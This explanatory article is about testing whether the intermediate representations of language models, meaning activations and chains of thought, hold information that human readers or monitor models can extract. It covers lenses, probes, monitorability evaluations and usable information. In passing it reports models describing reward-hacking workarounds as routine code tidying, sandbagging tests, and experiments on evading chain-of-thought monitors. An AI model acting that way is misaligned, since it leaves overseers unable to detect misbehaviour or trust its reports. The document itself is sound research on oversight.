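# Testing whether a model's intermediate representations hold information that humans cannot extract

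## Intermediate representations and who reads them

A language model computes many intermediate results before it answers a question, and most of them never reach the user. Some are lists of numbers inside the network. Others are text, since many current models write out their working before they answer. Researchers study both kinds of intermediate representation to find out how a model arrived at an answer and whether it did anything along the way that its developers would want to know about. This only works if people can extract the information a representation contains. Testing whether they can is difficult, because a reader who finds nothing may be looking at a representation that contains nothing to find.

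A problem used in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) illustrates the parts. It comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of simple maths word problems. James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, at 60 metres a sprint. How many metres does he run in a week? He runs nine sprints, so the answer is 540 metres.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist.

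Each layer does two things in turn. Attention brings information to one position in the text from that position and all earlier ones, so the vector at the word "week" can pick up both of the 3s that came before it. A feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out: each computes an update and adds it on. If h₀ is the starting vector for a token and Δₖ is everything that layer k adds, then after n layers the vector is

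hₙ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but any later layer can use what an earlier layer added, unless a layer in between removes it.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The sprint problem is about thirty tokens long, so the large GPT-2 would produce some 1,400 activations, or more than two million numbers, before it generated its first token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores to probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

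### Text that the model reads back

To answer the sprint problem immediately, a model has to compute the first digit of 540 in a single pass through its layers. Current models more often write intermediate steps first, such as "3 sprints, 3 times a week, makes 9 sprints". These steps are the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer and then uses as input.

The reading back is what makes it an intermediate value and not just a commentary. After each new token the model appends the token to the text so far and runs the longer text through the network. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

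Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is the model, Sₖ is the text after k steps, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Nothing else survives from one step to the next. (Models do keep a cache of earlier calculations to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens.) Their comparison is with a person in front of a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. Such a person would write down the 9, because otherwise the next round would have to start from the sprints again.

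Within a forward pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer's chain of thought is the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one. They use this to measure how long a calculation the model can do between one readable step and the next. They represent the whole computation as a graph in which each value is a node. If the model multiplies 3 by 3 and writes "9", the written 9 is a node, and so is an activation at layer 30. Each gives a value at one point in the computation, so a reader who sees the 9 would have to do more work to learn how the network multiplied 3 by 3.

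The numbers a program writes as intermediate steps may not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program works out each term from the earlier ones it has written down. A modified version adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It works exactly as well as the original, but a person who takes the written numbers at face value gets every term wrong.

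Training puts some pressure on real models to keep their text understandable to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model should keep using words much as people do, because it is trained to predict human writing. They expect this argument to weaken as developers put more effort into a later stage of training that rewards the model for solving hard problems, since the text must then also help solve them. The argument doesn't apply to activations, because nothing in ordinary training pushes them towards language.

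### Putting an activation into words

A person cannot read an activation of 1,600 numbers until some method translates it. This step is trivial for a chain of thought, which is already text.

The simplest method for reading activations is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post. The model applies its unembedding, which gives each token a raw score called a logit, only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an activation from an intermediate layer and lists the tokens that score highest. On GPT-2, the lists mostly made sense as rough guesses at the next word, which later layers refined. After the text "model with 175", an intermediate layer's top guess was "million", the model's final prediction was a comma, and the true next word was "billion".

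It is a bit surprising that the lens works. Nostalgebraist notes that a hypothetical model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors by some arbitrary amount at every layer. The activations would still hold all the information, but the lens would print nonsense. The method seems to work because the layers keep adding to one shared vector, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer. Nostalgebraist also warns that the lens shows only part of the information in the activations.

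The coordinates do drift. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, corrects for this with a method called the Jacobian lens. The method measures how a small change to an activation at a given layer changes the final-layer vectors, averages this effect over a thousand prompts, and stores the result as a matrix J. Ignoring a normalisation step, the logit lens scores tokens with Wh and the Jacobian lens with WJh, where W is the unembedding and h is the activation.

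The lens's best illustration is arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" correctly with no written working, and across its layers the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, the order in which a person would do the sum. The equivalent for James would be a 9 that appears before the 540. But the method can name only concepts that have their own single token, and its readouts are mostly noise through roughly the first third of a network. The noise might mean that the early layers hold nothing worth naming, or equally that the lens is the wrong tool for reading them.

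A verbalizer is a second language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words, so its output is not limited to a single token. However, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that their verbalizer sometimes described things that were not in the text, so a translation can add information as well as lose it.

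### Human readers and their stand-ins

Once a node is expressed in words, a reader has to answer questions from it. To test whether humans understand a model, the reader should be human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this in principle, but evaluators usually use another language model as a "much faster automated proxy".

A language model is a good proxy for human readers on coarse questions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the researchers read 100 chains of thought and marked whether the model had mostly tried to solve the problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. A language model scored 0.94 with each researcher, and the researchers scored 0.96 with each other. On harder material, the choice of model matters more. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with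 Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared language models with licensed Korean lawyers, who judged whether a piece of legal reasoning had covered the right issues and reached the right conclusion on each. The stronger models, from the Gemini and GPT families, agreed with the lawyers to a significant degree, but weaker open models did so only to a limited extent.

If the model standing in for a human reader is too weak, a readable representation will look opaque. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) probably provides the clearest evidence of this. To find out which steps in a chain of thought matter, the researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each step and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two steps remarked in nearly identical terms that there might be an error somewhere, but one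 had no effect while the other raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Off-the-shelf language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the measurement noise allowed. A model fine-tuned on the task did considerably better with the same kind of text, at least where the final answer was wrong, so part of the off-the-shelf models' shortfall came from their own weakness as readers.

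Models that stand in for human readers can also reach false conclusions. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports that, on factual and mathematical questions, weak models often accept a wrong answer if it comes with fluent reasoning, and strong models can be misled this way too.

The opposite error occurs when a stand-in does better than a person would. It gets less attention and may be more serious, because it makes a representation look understood when it isn't. The fine-tuned model in the experiment by Du and colleagues had learned from labelled examples, so its success is no evidence that a person reading the same steps would detect what it detected. A language model might also correctly interpret an odd use of words that it happens to share with the model under study. On something as easy as the sprint problem, any competent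 model that sees the question can work out 540 without reading the node, so its correct answer is no evidence about the node.

### Trained probes and chance accuracy

Researchers can also study activations with probes, which need no translation into words. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict some property. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on sums such as 327 + 471. They trained probes on the activation at the equals sign to predict the first digit the model was about to write. A probe that treated the digit as a point on a straight line had very low accuracy at every layer. One that treated it as an angle on a circle reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last few layers, using the same activations.

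Sun and colleagues then changed the probes' labels to the first digit of the correct sum. Several kinds of probe again exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, even though the data included many sums that the model got wrong. The probes might have learned to add, so the researchers checked layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of the two input numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the sum at that layer too, but they could do so only much deeper in the network. The researchers conclude that the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the result that the model fails to use fully.

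Any such score should be compared with chance accuracy, the score expected from guessing. Levy and colleagues offered four options per question in the human test that the sprint problem came from, so chance was 25 per cent. Sun and colleagues used probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. Their data had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so chance was 50 per cent, and most of the probes scored above 90 per cent. If some answers are more common than others in the data, the fair comparison is with the score from always giving the most common answer.

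A flexible classifier can learn almost any pattern, so probes also need a control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) train the same probe again on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one to get what they call selectivity. Probes built as small multi-layer networks with popular settings had very low selectivity. When selectivity is low, the probe may have found the property in the representation or picked up something spurious, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

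It is less clear what a probe's failure means. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) quotes one group of researchers who took low accuracy to suggest that the information was not in the representation, and another who added that it might be there but not in a useful form. This qualification is needed because the digit was in the activation, yet anyone who had tried only the straight-line probe would have concluded otherwise. People who read a chain of thought, or a list of words from a lens, could also miss information that the representation carries, which raises the question of how anyone would find out.

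## Testing understanding by asking questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues test whether a reader understands a node by asking questions about it. An evaluator writes the questions, shows the reader only the node, and counts the correct answers. A reader who fully understood the node should in principle be able to answer any question about it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a test of understanding for their measure of how long a model can calculate between readable steps. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the longest chain between such steps is at most 4,490 simple operations if every token counts as readable. Some researchers have proposed models that pass vectors from step to step in place of words. If nobody can read those vectors, the chain runs through all of the model's reasoning, so a hundred steps would make it roughly a hundred times as long. No precise definition of interpretability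 settles which nodes in the computation count as readable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing understanding by asking questions.

### Questions about the whole computation

Questions purely about a node are hard to mark because the correct answer has to come from somewhere other than the text the reader sees. Suppose a model working on James's sprints writes "9", and the evaluator asks what the 9 stands for. It probably stands for the number of sprints in a week, but the evaluator knows this only from reading the same text as the reader. Such a reading can be wrong, as the Catalan program that adds ten to every number shows.

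The solution is to ask about the entire computation. The evaluator picks a variable V and finds out its value independently, often by setting it. The reader sees only the node N and has to predict V. For example, the evaluator could add a note to half of the prompts saying that a professor got 640 metres. V is whether the prompt included the note, N is the chain of thought, and the reader has to work out from the chain of thought which prompts had it. Call a question of this kind, with an independently known answer, a probe question. (It has nothing to do with the trained probes that classify activations.)

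The drawback is that even a reader who understands the node completely may now get questions wrong, because the node may not contain the answer. Say the model mentions the professor in 40 per cent of the runs that include the note, and otherwise writes just what it would have written without it. A perfect reader will identify that 40 per cent. The remaining runs with the note look the same as runs without it, so the reader does best to answer "no note" for all of them. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, this gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 70 per cent. In general, the highest accuracy any reader can reach is

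Σₙ P(N = n) · maxᵥ P(V = v | N = n)

which is the probability of the likeliest value of V given the node, averaged over nodes. It equals 100 per cent only if the node settles V every time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a test in which a reader had to judge from the chain of thought whether the user had confirmed what the model did. Some of the reader's errors arose because the user had given approval in a later message that the reader could not see, so a better reader would have made the same errors.

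Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish two reasons why a reader might fail: the relevant information is missing from the representation, or it is present but the reader cannot understand it. They also point out that a reader can succeed without the information. A model doing a long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a reader who knows this can still follow the working. This suits their purpose of catching misbehaviour, but it is a drawback in a test of the node itself, as with the model that can work out 540 unaided.

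### Interventions, processes and outcomes

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and her colleagues at OpenAI, contains a large collection of such questions. A chain of thought is monitorable for some property of the model's behaviour if a monitor, normally another language model, can read it and predict that property. The questions fall into three families, which differ in how the evaluator learns the right answer.

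In an intervention evaluation, the evaluator changes the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and compares runs with and without the change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the reader's task as predicting whether the evaluator made the change. OpenAI describes the harder task of judging whether the change influenced the model's answer. That judgment is difficult to grade because a model that answers 640 after seeing the hint might have answered 640 without it.

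Guan and colleagues deal with this by running each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. The total effect is the rate of hinted answers with the hint minus the rate without it. Suppose the hint points to 640, and the model gives that answer in 6 of the 30 runs without the hint and 15 of the 30 with it. The total effect is 50 minus 20, or 30 percentage points, so the hint accounts for at least 9 of the 15 answers, or 60 per cent, though nobody can tell which nine. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that a useful monitor should therefore flag at least 60 per cent of the hinted answers, no matter which ones.

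With only 30 runs with the hint and 30 without, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect on about half of the problems. Guan and colleagues originally kept all of these problems, so monitors lost marks for failing to detect an influence that did not exist. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), scores seemed to fall late in a training run, but on inspection, many of the wrong answers the monitor had supposedly missed did not look like sandbagging.

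The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether the effect is real, and compute the score from the other 12. They count the effect as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Using the same runs for both steps would favour problems on which luck had exaggerated the effect. They also report no result when fewer than 10 per cent of the problems qualify. Too few qualified from about step 600 of that training run, so the apparent decline no longer appears in the results.

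Process evaluations use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. If the model gets the right answer, the evaluator knows which steps it must have taken, and the monitor has to identify them from the chain of thought. However, the evaluator's list of solutions may be incomplete, and if the model finds a solution that isn't on it, a monitor that describes that solution correctly will be marked wrong.

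In outcome-property evaluations, the evaluator measures a property of the model's output and the monitor has to predict it. The property might be reward hacking, where a model gets code to pass its tests without doing the work the tests were meant to check. On a set of coding tasks with impossible requirements, GPT-6 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more openly described bypassing the constraint. The evaluator could detect the workaround in both cases, but Astra's wording gave the monitor less evidence. Of the three families, this one is closest to what a developer wants from monitoring, since the properties include misbehaviour.

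### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, and plain accuracy is a poor way to score them. If a model cheats in 5 runs out of 100, a monitor that never reports cheating is 95 per cent accurate. Guan and colleagues use a score called g-mean², which is the true positive rate (the share of real yes cases that the monitor labels yes) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of real no cases that it labels no). The monitor that never reports cheating has a true positive rate of zero, so its g-mean² is zero.

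The table compares four readers on a set with equal numbers of yes and no cases.

| Reader | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Says yes to 97% of both classes | 0.97 | 0.03 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Always says yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Gets 90% of each class right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.81 |

The first three readers know equally little, but only the coin-flipper scores 0.25. A score below 0.25 therefore often reflects a strong bias towards one answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found this when they used a language model as a monitor and asked it whether another model was about to stop reasoning. It said yes in 97 per cent of cases, but yes was correct in only half, so its g-mean² was at most 0.06. When they had the monitor give a confidence from 0 to 100 instead, it ranked the cases slightly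 better than chance, but it still said yes too often at the best cut-off they found. Part of the problem was the monitor's threshold for saying yes, which g-mean² alone would not have revealed.

For interventions, the formula has two true negative rates:

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

TPR is the true positive rate, adjusted for the share of hinted answers that the hint can account for. TNR₀ is the true negative rate on runs without the hint, and TNR₁ is the true negative rate on runs in which the model saw the hint but gave a different answer. Without TNR₁, a monitor could score well by flagging every run with a hint.

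If nearly every run follows the hint, TNR₁ is calculated from very few cases. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), about 99 per cent of the answers switched, which left 15 negatives. The monitor wrongly flagged all 15, which would have made the whole score zero. The paper reports no score because the true negative rate could plausibly have been as high as 20 per cent. Papers also differ on how to handle sets with no negatives. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* counts the missing rate as 1, while *OwlSight* (2026) gives no score to a set that contains only one class. Scores with the same name are therefore not always comparable across papers.

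A low score can also have little to do with how readable the text is. OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and Astra's chains of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. Sol's own style may be easier for it to read, which would widen the gap. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought. An empty chain of thought is bad for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether people can understand what models write.

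In some tests the gap remained at longer lengths. Inserting a patient's opinion into a set of health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. It's unclear whether those chains of thought contained any trace of the patient's opinion that a better reader could have found.

### Legible text that covers the reasoning

An easier approach is to check that the text makes sense and includes the steps one would expect. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's answer.

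Their examples use a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4 and a longest side of 5. A full derivation from Pythagoras's theorem gets 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" is perfectly legible but gets only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from.

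To check the rater, the researchers damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility to half marks or less, and deleting paragraphs lowered coverage. They then rated five models on hard science, maths and reasoning problems, using only correct answers so that a model's confusion would not lower its scores. Average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 per cent of full marks and coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 per cent. The choice of rater made a small difference. Qwen3 235B, the lowest scorer, fell from 97.3 to 93.6 per cent on legibility when a smaller Gemini model rated it.

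Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of check "just a sanity check" and don't think it can certify that a node is interpretable, because the rater has no independent evidence of what the model used the text for. The rater only judges whether the text contains reasoning that would lead a person to the answer. A clear and complete text would still get full marks if the model had also stored information in its choice of synonyms.

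A more specific gap in the marking scheme is that a chain of thought gets full marks for coverage if it presents the answer to a multiple-choice question as a random guess. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer internally and still write that it guessed. They accept this risk because they designed the check to be an easy way for developers to notice when a change in training makes reasoning harder to follow, and they say it does not replace tests against deliberately evasive models. A sharp fall in legibility would be a useful warning, but high marks are much weaker evidence because there could still be information that no reader has noticed.

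### Average scores and stress tests

Probe questions have independent answers, but a good average on a fixed set of them can still hide a serious failure. If a set has a hundred yes-or-no questions of each of ten kinds, a reader who gets nine kinds right and guesses on the tenth will be about 95 per cent accurate. Adding more questions of the kinds the reader gets right would raise the average, although the reader would understand no more than before. The claim under test was that someone who understands a node can answer any question about it, and failure on the tenth kind is enough to refute that.

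A stress test is an evaluation that searches for probe questions the reader cannot answer. The evaluator looks at what the reader gets wrong, writes more questions like it, and repeats the process. If a monitor easily detects the professor's hint, the evaluator might try a subtler hint, or a prompt that encourages the model to find its own justification for 640. The test's result is the worst failure the search finds. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* partly follows this approach, using nine fixed tasks on which both language models and people often do no better than chance.

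Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers looked for prompts that would let a model evade a monitor on tasks the model could do only by reasoning in text. The models struggled to evade the monitor, which is evidence that the text was interpretable. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the researchers looked, because a better search might have succeeded.

If evaluators may ask anything, they can always find a question the reader can't answer by asking about something the node doesn't contain, such as an approval that the user gave in a later message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the information needed to answer the question be known to be present in the node.

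## Why the needed information must be known to be present

Information can be present in a representation but useless to the person reading it. For example, the number 8,051 has exactly two prime factors, 83 and 97, so it determines the last digit of the smaller factor, which is 3. A person who cannot factor 8,051 can only guess at that digit.

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest that gave entrants five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. Pomerance, who later invented one of the leading methods for factoring large numbers, could probably have tried every possible divisor up to 90 in that time, but spent the first couple of minutes looking for a trick and did not solve the problem, even though nothing about the number was unclear. There is a trick, since 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

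So before an evaluator can require that information be present, somebody has to decide what presence means.

### Mutual information

The standard definition from information theory ignores the reader's ability. It starts with entropy, H(V), which measures uncertainty about a variable V in bits. A fair yes-or-no question has an entropy of one bit, and a question with four equally likely answers has two. The mutual information between a node N and the variable V is the uncertainty about V that N removes:

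I(N; V) = H(V) − H(V | N)

The last term is the average uncertainty left for an ideal reader who sees N, knows exactly how often each node occurs with each value of V, and has unlimited time to think.

The model that sees a professor's note in half of its prompts mentions the professor in 40 per cent of those runs. Determining whether the note was there requires one bit of information. A fifth of all runs mention the professor, and these leave no uncertainty. In the other four fifths, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that the prompt had the note, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty. The average over all runs is 0.76 bits, so the chain of thought contains about 0.24 bits of the one bit needed. The 70 per cent limit on accuracy reflects the same shortfall on a different scale. A node can therefore contain part of the needed information, but it settles a question completely only when H(V |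 N) is zero.

The factoring question is at the other extreme. Suppose an evaluator picks many products of two large primes and asks for the last digit of the smaller prime in each. This digit, V, can be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and these are about equally common, so V has about two bits of entropy. The product determines its factors and therefore V, so the mutual information between the product and V is the full two bits.

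A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, states that no calculation on N can increase its mutual information with V:

I(f(N); V) ≤ I(N; V)

If a second model summarises a chain of thought with no other input, any information in the summary about the professor's note was already in the chain of thought. The theorem also applies one stage earlier, so a node that the model computes from its prompt cannot carry information about V that the prompt lacks.

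### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider a message encrypted with a method whose public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text. The encrypted and plain versions therefore have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, even though people can use only the plain version in practice.

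Their remedy is to measure information relative to a class of readers. Call the class R. Each reader f in R looks at N and gives a probability to every possible answer. The uncertainty left to the class is the lowest average surprise that any of its members can achieve:

H_R(V | N) = min over f in R of the average of −log₂ f(V | N)

Here f(V | N) is the probability that the reader gave to the answer that turned out to be right. H_R(V) is the same quantity for readers who do not see N. The usable information is the difference:

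I_R(N → V) = H_R(V) − H_R(V | N)

If R includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If R is the class of people who cannot factor, they can do no better with 8,051 than give each of the four possible digits a probability of a quarter. That leaves two bits of surprise, the same as without the number, so the usable information is zero. The final 1 of 8,051 doesn't help, because 1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 and 9 × 9 all end in 1. For people who can factor, the usable information is two bits.

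Usable information differs from mutual information in two ways that affect the test. First, it depends on direction. Multiplying 83 by 97 is easy, but recovering them from 8,051 is harder, and the difference becomes enormous for very large primes. Second, computation can create it. Decrypting a message or factoring a number adds no mutual information, but it makes an answer available to readers who could not reach it before. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the extreme case of a good pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long string. Without the key, no reader with realistic computing power can distinguish the string from coin flips.

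Milder cases occur in activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a property but low usable information if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form. For example, circular probes could read the first digit of a sum in Gemma 2 2B, but straight-line probes could not.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a refinement that is useful for testing readers. It measures what a representation adds to a baseline, meaning what the reader already has, by comparing a probe that sees only the baseline with one that sees both the baseline and the representation. For James's sprints, the baseline would be the question, from which any reader who can multiply can already get 540.

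The other refinement, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes, is a pointwise version of usable information. It applies to one representation and one answer instead of being an average, and it can be negative. For example, the earlier Catalan program adds ten to every number it writes. A reader might give the correct term, 14, a probability of one in four before looking at a node, then see "24", take it at face value, and lower the probability of 14 to one in a hundred. The pointwise usable information is then about −4.6 bits, even though the node contains the answer.

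### The argument, premise by premise

The case for requiring known presence is a short deduction.

1. A reader who fully understands N can answer any question that N settles.
2. N settles this question.
3. The reader fails to answer it.
4. So the reader does not fully understand N.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on the same reasoning for their requirement.

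The argument fails without the second premise. The first premise doesn't cover questions that N leaves open, so even a perfect reader may get them wrong. Suppose the evaluator inserts the professor's note, the chain of thought never mentions a professor, and the reader wrongly answers "no note". The note may have left no trace in the text, or it may have changed the wording in a consistent way that the model went on to use and the reader missed. The evaluator can't tell from the wrong answer which of these happened.

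The third premise should mean that the reader fails reliably, since anyone can misread a line once. The first premise assumes that a reader needs only understanding, which the case of 8,051 already puts in doubt.

When readers fail to predict V, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the information is present. This evidence isn't needed when a reader predicts V much better than chance and has no other source for it, because that success shows the information is there.

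### How much a failure should count

Evaluators are rarely certain that the information is present, so assigning its presence a probability is more realistic than treating it as simply true or false. Suppose an evaluator starts out 30 per cent confident that a reader doesn't understand a kind of node. If the information is present, a reader who understands that kind of node fails 5 per cent of the time, and a reader who lacks that understanding fails 60 per cent of the time. If it is absent, both fail 90 per cent of the time and guess correctly the other 10 per cent.

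If presence is certain, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the reader lacks understanding, after one failure, as

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215

or about 84 per cent. If presence is uncertain, the failure rates become mixtures. At a probability of 0.5, a reader who understands fails 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 90, or 47.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for four levels of confidence, on the assumption that presence has nothing to do with whether the reader understands.

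| Probability that the information is present | Failure rate with understanding | Failure rate without understanding | Probability of no understanding after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 13.5% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 75% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 87% | 31% |

If the probability that the information is present is only 0.1, a failure is almost worthless as evidence, since it moves the evaluator's estimate from 30 to 31 per cent. Even at 0.9, the one-in-ten doubt about presence lowers the estimate after a failure from 84 to 67 per cent, because readers who understand seldom fail when the information is present. Two thirds of their failures then come from the one case in ten where it is absent.

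The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens in real measurements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The model saw each study's estimate and sampling error, but it had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies in order to weight them correctly. Garg then trained probes on the activations to predict the total weight, which depends on this variation.

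On familiar data the probes explained 64 per cent of the variance in the total weight. On data in which sampling error was the main source of differences between studies, they explained only 40 per cent, and the model's own prediction errors rose at least twelvefold. It would be natural to conclude that the activations had become less informative about what the model had seen. But Garg had generated the data and could calculate the most that anyone could predict from the model's full input. This ceiling had fallen too, from 82 to 47 per cent. The floor, which is what the reported sampling errors alone would predict, had risen from 1 to 9 per cent. The share of the available range that the probes recovered was

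(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 on the familiar data

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 on the new data

The probes were therefore recovering about the same share of the available information as before. Their score fell because some of the information was no longer in the input. For most questions about large language models, nobody can calculate exactly the highest score that the available information allows, so a fall from 64 to 40 per cent would be much harder to interpret.

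### Searching for failures finds absent information

A stress test makes the problem worse because it selects for failures. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 questions about a node, and the node does not contain the answers to 50 of them. A reader who understands the node perfectly gets 1 per cent of the other 950 wrong, which is about 9 or 10 failures, and 90 per cent of the 50 wrong, which is 45. The questions with absent answers are 5 per cent of the total but cause about 83 per cent of the roughly 54 failures.

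An evaluator who then writes more questions like the failed ones will increase the share whose answers are absent. If the next 1,000 questions have the same make-up as the first set of failures, about 826 will ask for something absent. The same reader will miss about 743 of these and two of the rest, so a reader with perfect understanding will seem to fail about three questions in four. Asking each failed question a second time does not fix this, because it removes most of the careless slips but leaves nearly all the questions with absent answers.

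On the original set, the total number of failures would still separate good readers from bad ones. A reader who misses 60 per cent of the answerable questions would fail about 615 of the 1,000, against 54 for the perfect reader. A stress test loses that comparison because its result is the worst failure found, and bad failures will turn up for both readers.

Ordinary benchmarks for language models have the same difficulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that, on most of the benchmarks it examined, more than half of the models' failures could be attributed to faulty labels or similar noise in the questions. But even on versions of the benchmarks that the researchers had cleaned up, no leading model they tested got full marks on most of the tasks, so an evaluator who blamed every failure on the questions would have missed real weaknesses.

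Expert screening can leave faulty problems in a test set. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. One fault they screened for was a task description with several valid readings when the hidden tests accepted only one, so that a solver could fail because the description left out necessary information. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them, and acknowledges that faults remained after the screening. An evaluator's impression that a long chain of thought "must" contain an answer is therefore weak evidence, since even three experts per problem can't guarantee that a short task description contains what the solver needs.

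### What a node contains and how the model got there

Questions about the procedure that produced a node, rather than about the node's content, are especially likely to require information that is absent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it over a series of steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token at a time. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a reader can conclude that the model's best guess changed but cannot tell why from the drafts. The model may have corrected an arithmetic error, or 7 may just have fitted better with another word in the draft.

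A reader needs both drafts even to tell whether the guess changed. An evaluator therefore has to specify which nodes the reader may see before asking whether those nodes contain the answer.

The same gap exists in principle for a chain of thought. Levy and colleagues argue that the tokens a model writes are best understood as a state, the stored values a process needs to continue, rather than a log of what the process has done. Different calculations can arrive at the same state, so the state does not determine which one took place.

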